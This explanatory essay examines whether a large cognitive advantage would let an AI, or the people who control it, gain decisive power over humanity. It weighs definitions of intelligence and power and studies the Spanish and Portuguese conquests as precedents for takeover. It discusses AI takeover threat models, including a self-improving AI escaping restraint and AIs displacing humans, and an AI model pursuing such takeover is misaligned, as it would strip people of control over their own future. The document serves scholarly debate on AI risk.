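# Would a large intelligence advantage give an AI, or the people who control it, decisive power over humanity?

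## The claim and its terms

Many people who expect a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a machine far better than any person at thinking could overcome all of humanity together if it set out to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that just as the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, humanity's fate would come to depend on the machine. Some writers on national security make much the same assumption when they warn that the first country to own such a machine could dominate the rest.

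Written out, the reasoning has three steps.

1. AI comes to exceed humans in cognitive ability by a wide margin.
2. A wide gap in cognitive ability brings an overwhelming advantage in gaining power.
3. So the AI, or whoever commands it, could prevail against everyone else.

Cognitive ability means skill at learning, reasoning, predicting and planning, regardless of how much its owner gets done with it. Power means the ability to bring about what one wants, even when others resist. Step 1 is a forecast about technology. Step 2 is a general claim about how cognitive ability relates to power, which people try to support with analogies from history and biology.

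Sebastian Benthall's critique *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) summarizes Bostrom's view as the proposition that a system with "sufficient intelligence relative to other intelligent systems" will determine the fate of the world. If every AI that failed to prevail is said to have lacked "sufficient" intelligence, no observation could count against the proposition. A useful version needs some idea of how much power a given gap in intelligence would give, and Benthall complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify.

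The argument concerns what an AI could do, not what it would want. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) gives the standard reason for separating these questions. Its "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so we can infer little about an AI's ultimate aims from its great ability. The paper also argues that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, because these help with almost anything, but that is a claim about motive. Someone can believe that an AI could take over and expect that none will try, or believe that some AIs will want power and doubt that they could get it.

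### What would count as winning

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is far better than humans at thinking in "virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't mention what the system owns or controls, so a system on a disconnected computer could still qualify. But "virtually all domains" is broad enough to include military strategy and persuasion, and anyone who reads it that way assumes part of step 2 in step 1.

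Bostrom calls the winning position a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other advantages big enough to give its holder "complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets an even higher bar and requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. The requirement also changes over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction. An AI that could wreck civilization but would perish along with it would not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, so showing that world domination is out of reach would not rule out that danger.

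Even with hindsight it can be hard to say who has had such an advantage. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant proposed the Spanish in sixteenth-century America and the United States in the first year of the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace thought American domination plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world and that a small group would have found it hard to dominate in the same way.

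### Three versions of the claim

People who accept the conclusion often have quite different events in mind.

In the single-AI version, one system outthinks everyone. Bostrom's book discusses a case in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design until nobody can restrain it. This version depends entirely on how well one system thinks, so it requires the largest intelligence gap.

In the many-AIs version, large numbers of AI workers and AI-run firms outproduce the human economy, and people lose control of events because they no longer supply much that anyone needs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026), finds this more plausible than a single AI outthinking everybody. This version requires less brilliance than the single-AI version because much of the AIs' advantage comes from copying and speed. It leaves open whether the AIs would act together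 as one conqueror or compete with each other.

In the human-group version, a company, a state or a faction wins by using AI that follows its instructions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats this as a distinct school of thought and cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive during a rapid burst of AI progress. The AI needs no ambitions of its own, because its controllers (the people whose instructions it follows) supply the motive. They start with money, legal standing and perhaps an army, but they face rivals who may own similar systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says that "advantage is necessarily relative" and argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other nuclear powers' ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

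Evidence about one version of the claim can be almost irrelevant to another. Proof that no single AI could outplan eight billion people would not refute the version about many AIs, and an AI with no ambition of its own could still give decisive power to the people who control it.

### The definitional trap

Everything so far depends on what "intelligence" means, and one popular meaning settles the argument too cheaply.

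In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) surveyed expert definitions and distilled them into a formal measure. They informally summarise intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus. It makes step 2 of the argument true by definition, because a far more intelligent AI is then far better at achieving its goals, and power is just the ability to achieve one's goals, even against resistance. But step 2 is then no longer a claim about actual AI systems. Nobody could call a system highly intelligent because it proves theorems or writes good software without first seeing how much it gets its way in the world, so all of the uncertainty moves to step 1.

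Legg and Hutter's formal measure is more precise than the slogan. It adds up the reward that an agent can expect across all computable environments, giving more weight to simple ones. Because the result is a kind of average, a high score doesn't guarantee success in any particular environment. A high-scoring agent could still start with no money and no way to handle physical objects, in a world where other people own everything. People who use the slogan in arguments about AI tend to leave out this qualification.

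Judging minds by results also gives strange rankings. In a passage on testing animals, Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring. Patel notes that defining intelligence as achieving goals would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

The alternative is to define intelligence as reasoning skill. Bostrom's 2012 paper uses the term to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and explicitly excludes "achieving objectives". An examiner can test for these abilities without giving the AI power. Whether they lead to power is then an empirical question. A big advantage in planning might bring a big advantage in power,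 or only a modest one because something else needed for power is scarce.

It is a mistake to show that an AI is intelligent in the sense of reasoning well, and then draw conclusions that follow only if it is intelligent in the sense of getting its way. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) accuses Bostrom of a similar mistake. It finds three meanings of intelligence in his book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. This criticism matters most for what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, which include hacking, social manipulation and technology research. A machine that beats people at every cognitive task has all of these from the start, but one that excels only at prediction and planning might lack several.

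The charge of loose usage seems fair, but it is weaker than it looks as a refutation of the claim about power. A defender can consistently use the broad, every-task meaning, on which the critique itself rates the superpowers "highly likely". If the critique is right, the defender would then have to give up expecting a very fast takeoff and absurd goals, but neither is part of the three steps above.

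Carlsmith asks whether an AI outperforms the best humans at tasks which, done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world", and he names scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking and persuasion. This replaces one vague question with two that people can investigate: how far AI exceeds people at each task, and how much power comes from outperforming them. He admits that the standard is imprecise and that the answer to the second question can shift dramatically as society and technology change.

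The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *My AI Opinions* (2026) and estimates separately when AI will reach superhuman ability and when it could have decisive power. He gives even odds that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields will arrive within four years of AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives even odds that the "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, will come within ten years of that same starting point. He thinks it probably requires wide use of superhuman AI throughout society, or else a much stronger system with some unknown amount of such use. He presents these estimates as guesses, but they can differ only if "superintelligent" is not defined as "unstoppable".

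### Whether intelligence is the right quantity

Some critics would drop the word "intelligence" altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale. Their more important objection is that the property that matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and tools. On this account, people are powerful because of their technology, and AI is a further addition to that technology.

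They also say that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They make an exception for fields such as chess, where speed matters so much that the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But they expect few real-world tasks to be like that, and they predict that forecasting and persuasion will not be.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, answered in a 2025 reply that all this "obfuscates rather than clarifies". Its favorite rebuttal is an April Fools' paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), which applies the usual objections to superintelligence to size and concludes that no machine could be larger than a human. The paper argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, weight or volume, that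 humans are already universally large because they can stand on chairs, and that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. The AI Futures Project adds that a snake forty feet long and six inches wide may or may not be bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. Carlsmith likewise notes that although many things make a house good to live in, a mansion can still be preferable to a shack.

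The reply is right about scale. Vague edges do not erase large differences, and step 1 makes sense without any single number for intelligence. But a jumbo jet is enormously larger than a human, and a human still controls it. The parody therefore defends the idea of a cognitive gap but not the step from that gap to power. The defender has to explain why cognitive ability differs from size in this respect. The obvious candidate is that people use planning to control large objects in the first place, but that is a substantive claim, and a parody about size can't establish it.

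Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred quantity, the ability to modify one's environment, is also incomplete, because it can grow for everybody at once, as it did with electricity. The argument above is about prevailing over others, and a rise in humanity's total ability is weak evidence of who would prevail. Their point about people with AI also assumes that the AI is on the people's side. If the contest is with the AI itself, people have to rely on other systems, which may or may not be as good.

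The part of their objection that survives is a claim about causes. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that power must follow, and think people can keep even very capable systems from acquiring enough power to be dangerous. This directly contradicts step 2, and it is a better objection than any about the word "intelligence".

The two camps have since narrowed the dispute. In a joint essay of November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that things "would not be normal at all" if, within a decade, developers built and deployed AI that could learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They disagree about whether anyone can build such AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it requires a long feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. The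 AI Futures side expects automated AI research to speed up development dramatically.

### The evidence on offer

Nobody has seen humanity face a much smarter opponent, so all the evidence for step 2 is indirect. Small forces did take over in the Spanish conquests, but both sides were human, so the conquests are better evidence about modest advantages than about a cognitive gap. Human dominance over other animals does involve such a gap, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of tools and of knowledge that people inherit from one another. Carlsmith calls the argument from this dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight", and notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

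Comparisons among living people provide plenty of data, but only over a narrow range of ability. Games such as chess let researchers measure how large a handicap skill can overcome, but under rules that players can't change. Contests between AI and human experts test AI directly, though succeeding at a task is not the same as gaining power. The record of how long it takes to turn a good idea into a working weapon or factory is relevant to every version of the claim. For the version about a human group, the nearest precedent is probably the early nuclear age, when one state had a weapon that no other had and did not conquer the world with it.

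## How Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque won

Writers on AI who argue from past conquests usually cite three men. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Incas in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque took a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1510 and 1515. Each led a force that looks far too small for what it achieved. Historians still argue about how they did it, and much of the argument is about who else fought on their side.

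### Mexico, 1519–1521

The Aztecs ruled from Tenochtitlan, an island city in a lake where Mexico City now stands. Davíd Carrasco, a historian of religion, describes Tenochtitlan as the center of a tributary empire of more than four hundred cities and towns.

Two Spanish expeditions had already reached the Mexican coast when Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519. The anthropologist Ross Hassig, in *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (2016), puts his force at about 450 men, while HistoryNet, a popular history site, puts it at 630. Cortés reached the site of Veracruz in April, allied with the coastal Totonacs and left a third of his men in a fortified settlement there. In August he marched inland with about 300 Spaniards, a few dozen local warriors and 200 porters.

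In September Cortés ran into the army of Tlaxcala, an independent state that had long been at war with the Aztecs and was losing. Spanish guns and crossbows broke up the Tlaxcalan formations, but the Spaniards were too few to exploit the gaps. After three weeks they had lost more than 45 men and had almost no food left. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed them by continuing to fight. Instead they offered an alliance, which Cortés reported as a victory. The Tlaxcalans were divided about it. According to Hassig's study of their general Xicotencatl, he refused four orders from his rulers to stop fighting and gave in only after part of his army had withdrawn.

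Cortés entered Tenochtitlan on November 8, 1519, without a fight. He later wrote that he seized the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, within a week and governed the empire through him for months. Hassig accepts this account, but the historian Camilla Townsend makes a strong case against it in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). A few hundred Spaniards in a city of perhaps a quarter of a million people depended on their hosts for food. Cortés sent nobody word of his triumph during the months he supposedly ruled, and one of his captains recalled that the men could not go a musket shot from their quarters without permission. Cortés also had a legal motive to claim that Moctezuma had submitted early. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, and an early submission made all later resistance rebellion. Townsend dates the arrest to April 1520, when a second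 Spanish force landed under Pánfilo de Narváez with orders to bring Cortés back. If she is right, Cortés spent the winter as a guest and then held Moctezuma hostage for about eighty days.

Cortés went to the coast with 266 men and beat Narváez, more by bribery than by fighting, and most of Narváez's men joined him. He had left Pedro de Alvarado in the capital with 80 Spaniards. While Cortés was away, Alvarado massacred unarmed Aztecs at a religious festival, and the city revolted. Cortés got back in with about 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcalans but was then trapped. On the night of June 30, 1520, with Moctezuma dead and the food nearly gone, he tried to slip out along a causeway. Hassig counts more than 860 Spaniards lost and fewer than 500 survivors. Townsend puts the Spanish dead on the causeways at between 400 and 600, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. The Spaniards also lost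 all their cannons.

The Aztecs had won by any ordinary standard. The survivors reached Tlaxcala and, according to Fitch's *The Reconquest of Mexico* (2004), complained of having to pay for food and water there with the gold they had carried out. But the Tlaxcalan rulers renewed the alliance. Smallpox, which had come with Narváez's men, swept the Valley of Mexico in October. Cortés and his allies marched back at the end of December and set up a base at Texcoco, the empire's second city. Its king fled, and a rival claimant to his throne rode with the Spaniards. Over the next months, Cortés and his allies attacked three other lakeside cities, and the defenders drove them back each time.

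The siege began on May 22, 1521. Three columns advanced on the causeways, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 native allies. Thirteen brigantines, small sailing ships with oars and a cannon apiece, guarded their flanks and cut off the canoes that brought food and water. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives between 100,000 and 300,000 defenders, so wide a range that the figure is little better than a guess. On August 13 one of the brigantines caught the last Aztec ruler, Cuauhtemoc, escaping in a canoe.

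### Why Tenochtitlan fell

Cortés fought alongside a large native army, which the old story of a few hundred adventurers leaves out. Hassig puts the Spaniards at no more than one percent of the besieging force and suspects that native leaders, not Cortés, commanded whenever large armies took the field. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, reports that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part. A hostile review of his book, Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), complained that earlier historians had already debunked most of these myths, which suggests that the importance of the allies was not a fringe opinion by then.

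Although Hassig credits the Tlaxcalans with most of the initiative, he thinks the attack would have failed without Spanish guns. In his account, Tlaxcalan and Aztec armies had much the same weapons, armor and tactics, so neither could easily break the other's line. Spanish guns and crossbows hit harder and from farther away, so a few hundred men could open a breach for tens of thousands of allies to pour through and turn the enemy's flanks. Late in the siege, Aztec armies inside the city were still beating the allied ones, and the Spaniards began hiding gunners in native dress among the allied troops to lure the Aztecs into a charge.

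Townsend puts technology first, and means much more by it than guns. Steel armor protected the Spaniards from arrows almost completely, so it hardly mattered that an archer could shoot six times as fast as a man with a gun. Three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Mounted men could also raid a village for food or burn it. Cortés wrote that he burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses, before Tlaxcala asked for peace. Townsend thinks these attacks decided Tlaxcala's choice, whereas Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans shrewdly chose peace because they had found a use for the Spaniards. Tlaxcala was losing one war and could not sustain a second, so it had both reasons. Historians will probably never be able to tell which mattered more from the surviving testimony, most of which comes from Spaniards.

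Townsend argues that the ships mattered more than any weapon because they could keep bringing reinforcements. Seven arrived in mid-1520 and three more early in 1521. By late April, less than a year after the flight from the city, Cortés had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, about 700 foot soldiers and 18 cannons. The Aztecs could not attack Cuba or Spain, so they would have had to defeat every new force that arrived. She therefore calls a Spanish victory inevitable, if not under Cortés then under someone soon after him.

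In Hassig's account, the outcome was much closer. Ships could not safely cross the Gulf during the hurricane season, from June to November, so Cortés knew that his powder would soon run out and that no more would come before winter. He continued the siege and apparently didn't tell his allies. Hassig believes that if it had lasted a few weeks longer, the war would almost certainly have turned against Cortés. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because she is judging a whole series of possible campaigns and he is judging only one. Hassig also thinks Spanish expansion into Mexico was probably bound to come in some form.

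The effect of disease is harder to judge. Hassig estimates that smallpox killed about 40 percent of the people of central Mexico within a year. The historian Francis Brooks argues that the outbreak was mild, no worse than those of contemporary Europe, but Robert McCaa's *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994) disputes this. Even if Hassig is right, the military effect is uncertain, because the epidemic killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies. Townsend declines to call it decisive for that reason. The clearest damage was to Aztec leadership. Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahua, died of smallpox in early December, and the next ruler, Cuauhtemoc, had to keep wavering subject cities loyal when an enemy army was about to return.

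### The Spaniards as gods

According to a popular explanation, the Aztecs expected the god Quetzalcoatl to return from the east in 1519, took Cortés for him and lost the will to resist. If that were true, most of the detail above would be unnecessary.

Townsend shows that little evidence supports the story that the Mexicans took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl. One of the first writers to claim in print that they took the Spaniards for gods was Francisco López de Gómara, Cortés's former chaplain, who published in 1552 and had never crossed the Atlantic. Cortés boasted of much else but never wrote that anyone thought him divine. Susan Gillespie, another historian, examined every sixteenth-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl and found that nobody had put together the familiar version of the story before the 1560s. It took shape in the Florentine Codex, which native students compiled under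 the friar Bernardino de Sahagún. In the Codex, the Mexicans also take an earlier captain, who landed in 1518, for Quetzalcoatl, which undermines the supposed coincidence that Cortés arrived in the year the god was due to return.

The students had a reason to like the tale. They were sons and grandsons of the priests and nobles who were supposed to foresee such events, and a prophecy meant that their elders had foreseen this one. The omens in the Codex also match, almost exactly, passages in Greek and Latin books that the students had at school.

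The story is partly based on fact, since speakers of Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god." But the word also covered sorcerers, capricious powers and the human performers who played gods in ceremonies, and people needed some word for the newcomers. Cortés seems to have understood the ambiguity. He once sent a lame, scarred, one-eyed old musketeer through the forest, firing into the air, to play the *teotl* for some villagers. When the Spaniards approached, Moctezuma tried sending sorcerers against them, as people in his world did against human enemies.

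Moctezuma's known actions look like ordinary statecraft. He had the coast watched from 1517, sent painters to record the Spaniards' men, horses and boats, and kept messengers running in relays as the Spaniards marched inland. Letting them into the city was at least partly a political decision. Hassig thinks there were more than enough elite warriors on hand to stop them, even though most Aztec men were working in the fields at that time of year. Townsend argues that Moctezuma knew by then that the Spaniards won battles in open country. In her account, the nearby towns put up with Aztec arrogance in return for peace, so a long and bloody fight near the capital could have cost him the empire even if he won. López de Gómara gave much the same reason, although he also wrote that the Spaniards were taken for gods.

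### Peru, 1532–1572

The Inca empire ran down the Andes from southern Colombia to northern Chile. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts the ethnic Incas at about 100,000 in a population of 8 to 10 million, so Pizarro attacked an empire that a small minority had recently built by conquest.

The Inca empire was also coming out of a civil war. The emperor Huayna Capac died in the 1520s (PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* gives the spring of 1528) as an epidemic spread through his camp. Two of his sons, Huascar in Cusco and Atahualpa in the north, fought over the succession. Atahualpa's generals had just captured Huascar when Pizarro marched inland.

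The standard view, which *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) treats as well documented, is that Huayna Capac died of smallpox, which had spread from one native group to another ahead of the Spaniards. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez 2013) questions whether smallpox killed him, although McCaa had earlier argued that the disease was severe in Mexico. As early as 1894, the Peruvian scholar Pablo Patrón had proposed bartonellosis, a disease native to the Andes. The diagnosis affects how we explain Pizarro's victory. He benefited from the split in the empire either way, but if the disease was smallpox, contact with Europeans had helped cause that split before he arrived, whereas if it was a local fever, he was very lucky in his timing.

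Pizarro reached Cajamarca on November 15, 1532, with 168 men, about 60 of them mounted. PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel* says that Atahualpa had 80,000 troops camped nearby and that more than 7,000 Incas were dead within a day. Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Xerez, put the dead at about 2,000.

Pizarro's 168 men won by ambush, without fighting the main body of the 80,000-strong Inca army. Atahualpa accepted an invitation to meet in the town square and came with several thousand attendants, most of whom had left their weapons behind. The Spaniards were hiding in the buildings around the square. At a signal they fired their few guns, charged out on horseback and cut their way to the emperor's litter. The crowd could not get out, and the Spaniards by their own account lost nobody. Adam Herring, a specialist in the period, told SMU that the Incas were overconfident and did not understand what horses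 and metal weapons could do. Nobody in Peru had faced a cavalry charge before, so surprise mattered as much as the Spaniards' weapons.

Atahualpa was more useful to Pizarro as a hostage than Moctezuma had been to Cortés. The Inca government depended on one man's orders, and Atahualpa kept giving them from captivity for about eight months. He told his generals not to attack and had treasure brought from across the empire to fill a room with gold as his ransom. He also had Huascar killed so that the Spaniards couldn't use him. More Spaniards arrived during those months, and in July 1533 they executed Atahualpa despite the ransom.

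On the road to Cusco, Pizarro could present himself as the man who had rid Huascar's supporters of their enemy. The Cañari of the north fought for the Spaniards because Atahualpa's armies had treated them brutally in the war. The Huanca of the central highlands, who had always disliked Inca rule, gave the Spaniards soldiers, food and porters. In Cusco, Pizarro crowned Manco, another of Huayna Capac's sons, as a puppet ruler.

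In 1536 Manco turned on the Spaniards. According to HistoryNet, 70 horsemen sent out of Cusco to look for him found a valley covered with Inca troops. Estimates of his army run from 100,000 upward. Fewer than 200 Spaniards in the city, with native auxiliaries, held out for most of a year. The siege is better evidence than Cajamarca that horses and steel gave the Spaniards an advantage, because the Incas were by now fully armed, knew what they faced and had chosen when to attack. But the advantage depended on terrain. In the mountain gorges, Manco's general Quizo Yupanqui wiped out several relief columns by rolling boulders onto them. He then attacked Lima, on the coastal plain, where cavalry could ride, and was defeated and killed.

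Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains northwest of Cusco, and founded a smaller Inca state there. The military historian John Guilmartin, in an essay for Andrien and Adorno's *Transatlantic Encounters* (1991), dates the invasion and overthrow of the empire to 1532 to 1539, far longer than the single afternoon at Cajamarca. McCaa and colleagues quote a Spanish description from June 1565 of Vilcabamba's ruler, Titu Cusi, as a man of about forty with a few smallpox scars on his face. Vilcabamba lasted until 1572, when the Spaniards took it and beheaded the last Inca, Túpac Amaru, in the square at Cusco.

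SuperSummary's guide to Restall's book lists five factors that he thinks together explain both conquests, with epidemic disease first and the disunity of native peoples second. For Peru, disunity might well belong ahead of disease. The division of the empire let Pizarro reach Cajamarca, kept half the Inca nobility from resisting in 1533 and gave him allies. The other causes were horses, steel and a willingness to commit treachery at a parley, but it is hard to imagine his 168 men surviving against a united empire that had expected them.

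### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

The Portuguese case is a good comparison because the Portuguese lacked many of the advantages the Spanish had in the Americas. Asia already had smallpox, horses, steel and gunpowder. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, remark that 168 men with 67 horses, the force with which Pizarro brought down the Incas, could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire.

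Albuquerque, who became governor of Portuguese India in 1509, took the port of Goa from the sultanate of Bijapur early in 1510, lost it within months and took it back in November. Timoji, a local sea captain who had a quarrel with Bijapur's governor, had urged him to attack and supplied men. Both sides had artillery, and the defenders included Europeans. An Italian who took part wrote that the victors killed around 2,000 people, nearly all of them Turks or renegade Christians, and that Venetians and Genoese were the most numerous of the renegades.

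When Albuquerque arrived in 1511, Malacca, on the Malay Peninsula, was a trading city of more than 100,000 people with no regular walls and, by contemporary accounts, few gunners and little powder. A bombardment from his ships failed, so 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian allies stormed the wooden stockade, and the inhabitants fled. He built a timber fort within a month, then tore down mosques and houses for stone to build a permanent one. The Portuguese held Malacca for 130 years, through repeated sieges by its neighbors, until the Dutch took it.

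At Hormuz, the island that controlled the entrance to the Persian Gulf, Albuquerque forced the ruler to promise tribute in 1507 but lost control when several of his captains deserted him. When he returned in 1515, a minister dominated the young king. Albuquerque had the minister murdered at a meeting, kept the king on the throne as a dependent and put a Portuguese garrison in the fortress. This was the only Portuguese success that resembled Cajamarca, and it depended on a quarrel within the palace.

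Between these victories, he failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea. His men tried to scale the walls in 1513, but their ladders broke under the weight. In *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, Roger Lee de Jesus (2021) concludes from the defeat that the Portuguese were much less formidable where their ships could not help, and that their commanders lost control of the operation.

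The Portuguese were superior at sea. In 1502 a Portuguese squadron met some twenty large and seventy small Indian ships off the Malabar Coast. It sailed past in line, firing heavy guns at the waterline and lighter ones at the crowded decks, reloaded with premeasured bags of powder, then turned and attacked again. The Indian ships had many guns, but none big enough to damage a hull. De Jesus adds that the Portuguese were often fighting merchants defending their trade, because few Asian states kept a navy of the European kind. Michael Pearson has argued that the sultans and nobles of Gujarat, for instance, drew their power from land and took little interest in the sea, though more recent research finds his account too simple.

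On land, the Portuguese had only a small advantage, and it soon disappeared. When Albuquerque returned from Malacca in 1512, Bijapur's troops held a fort next to Goa, and his ships' guns could not force it to surrender. He won with disciplined formations of pikemen and gunners, a method he got from Portuguese veterans of the wars in Italy. By 1547, neither side had a clear advantage. That year a later governor, João de Castro, landed about 1,800 men to face the sultan of Gujarat. The sultan tried to draw them inland, away from their boats, but Castro recognized the plan and went back to the shore, and neither would fight on the other's ground.

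Troop numbers in old accounts can be unreliable. Some Portuguese chroniclers wrote that 80,000 men from Calicut attacked about a hundred Portuguese at Cochin in 1504. De Jesus puts the attackers at 5,000 at most, against roughly 130 Portuguese and the army of Cochin. The figure of 80,000 Incas at Cajamarca deserves the same suspicion, although the Incas vastly outnumbered the Spanish by any estimate.

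Historians also disagree about the pattern as a whole. Parker is the best-known advocate of the view that a European "military revolution" made overseas conquest possible through heavy cannon, ships that could carry it, low, angled fortresses and infantry that fired in volleys. J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* (2018) that overseas expeditions had none of the features that defined the revolution in Europe. He credits local allies and, above all, European deference to powerful states. The two sides are closer on Mexico and Peru, since Subrahmanyam and Parker agree that the Spaniards had no particular need of the new methods there. Steel swords and cavalry, which did matter, were centuries old. Sharman's position explains why the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean held harbors and islands, paid attention to what inland rulers would tolerate and left the great land empires alone.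 But it gives too little weight to ships, which the Portuguese needed to reach Malacca and supply their force there.

### How far control reached

In Mexico, too, the famous date marks the fall of a city. Hassig notes that full pacification took many years, and Restall's *Seven Myths* has a chapter on what he calls "The Myth of Completion." The last independent Maya kingdom, in what is now Guatemala, held out until 1697. Even near the capital, Spanish authority was weak at first. An early friar admitted that for five years people paid no attention to the priests, and that when Cortés ordered native nobles to send their sons to a mission school, they sent their servants' children instead, expecting the Spaniards not to notice.

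Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* argues, according to Asian Review of Books, that the West's victory in this period was largely illusory. That seems fair for the Portuguese in Asia and for much of the American interior, but it is too strong for Tenochtitlan and Cusco. The Aztecs and Incas never recovered these capitals, and most of the native allies who had hoped to use the Spaniards against an old enemy became subjects of the Spanish crown.

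### What the conquerors had inherited

Nothing indicates that the conquerors were innately cleverer than the people they defeated. Townsend argues that the gap in technology was large but did not reflect any gap in intelligence. She follows the biologist Jared Diamond, who traces the difference to plants. The Fertile Crescent had protein-rich wild wheat and peas that made farming worthwhile early, while Mexicans needed thousands of years to breed maize from a nearly useless wild grass. Eurasians therefore settled down sooner and had longer to accumulate tools. Scholars have disputed parts of Diamond's theory, but any explanation along these lines implies that individual soldiers owed their advantage to tools their society had accumulated. Cortés's men did not invent steel, gunpowder or the ocean-going ship, and few of them could have explained how to make any of these.

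How their opponents adapted supports this. Within months the Aztecs were fighting with captured lances, making extra-long spears to bring down horses and steering their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim. They lured two brigantines into shallow water and captured them. When they captured a cannon, they understood its value at once, but they had neither the skill nor the ammunition to use it and knew this, so they sank it in the lake. In Peru, Manco learned to ride, and at Ollantaytambo in 1537 he flooded the plain to bog down the Spanish cavalry. The Aztecs and Incas lacked powder mills, foundries and a few generations of practice.

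The Spaniards did no better when they tried something unfamiliar. As their gunpowder ran low in the last weeks at Tenochtitlan, one of Cortés's men, who claimed to have fought in Italy, offered to build a catapult. It threw its stone straight up, and the stone landed almost where it had started. Aztec witnesses remembered the Spaniards standing around the catapult, jabbing their fingers in each other's faces.

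They also drew on experience of earlier conquests. Spaniards had been subduing Caribbean islands for a quarter of a century when Cortés landed, and he had taken part in the conquest of Cuba. By then, looking for discontented subjects, recruiting interpreters and seizing the ruler were familiar methods. Pizarro had spent three decades in the Caribbean and Panama and knew what Cortés had done. Albuquerque had fought for years in Morocco. Print and regular shipping spread such knowledge among Europeans who had never met. The artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec goldwork at an exhibition in Brussels in July 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, when the Aztecs did not yet have a settled name for the Spaniards. In 1532, Atahualpa seems to have known nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

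People who already belonged to the same network of trade and warfare as the Europeans caught up fast. In 1513 Albuquerque told his king that craftsmen in Goa made iron guns better than the Germans did, and he complained that his enemies had remodeled their artillery and fortresses on Portuguese lines. In 1548 another Portuguese, Francisco de Lima, wrote home in disappointment that the entire world was full of firearms.

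## The argument from the conquests to AI

The best-known argument from these conquests to AI is Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Afonso is Albuquerque. Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had read only Wikipedia articles on the three men when he wrote it, and he warned readers that he was no historian. He cautiously concluded from the conquests that a small AI taking over the world in mildly favorable circumstances was less implausible than people supposed.

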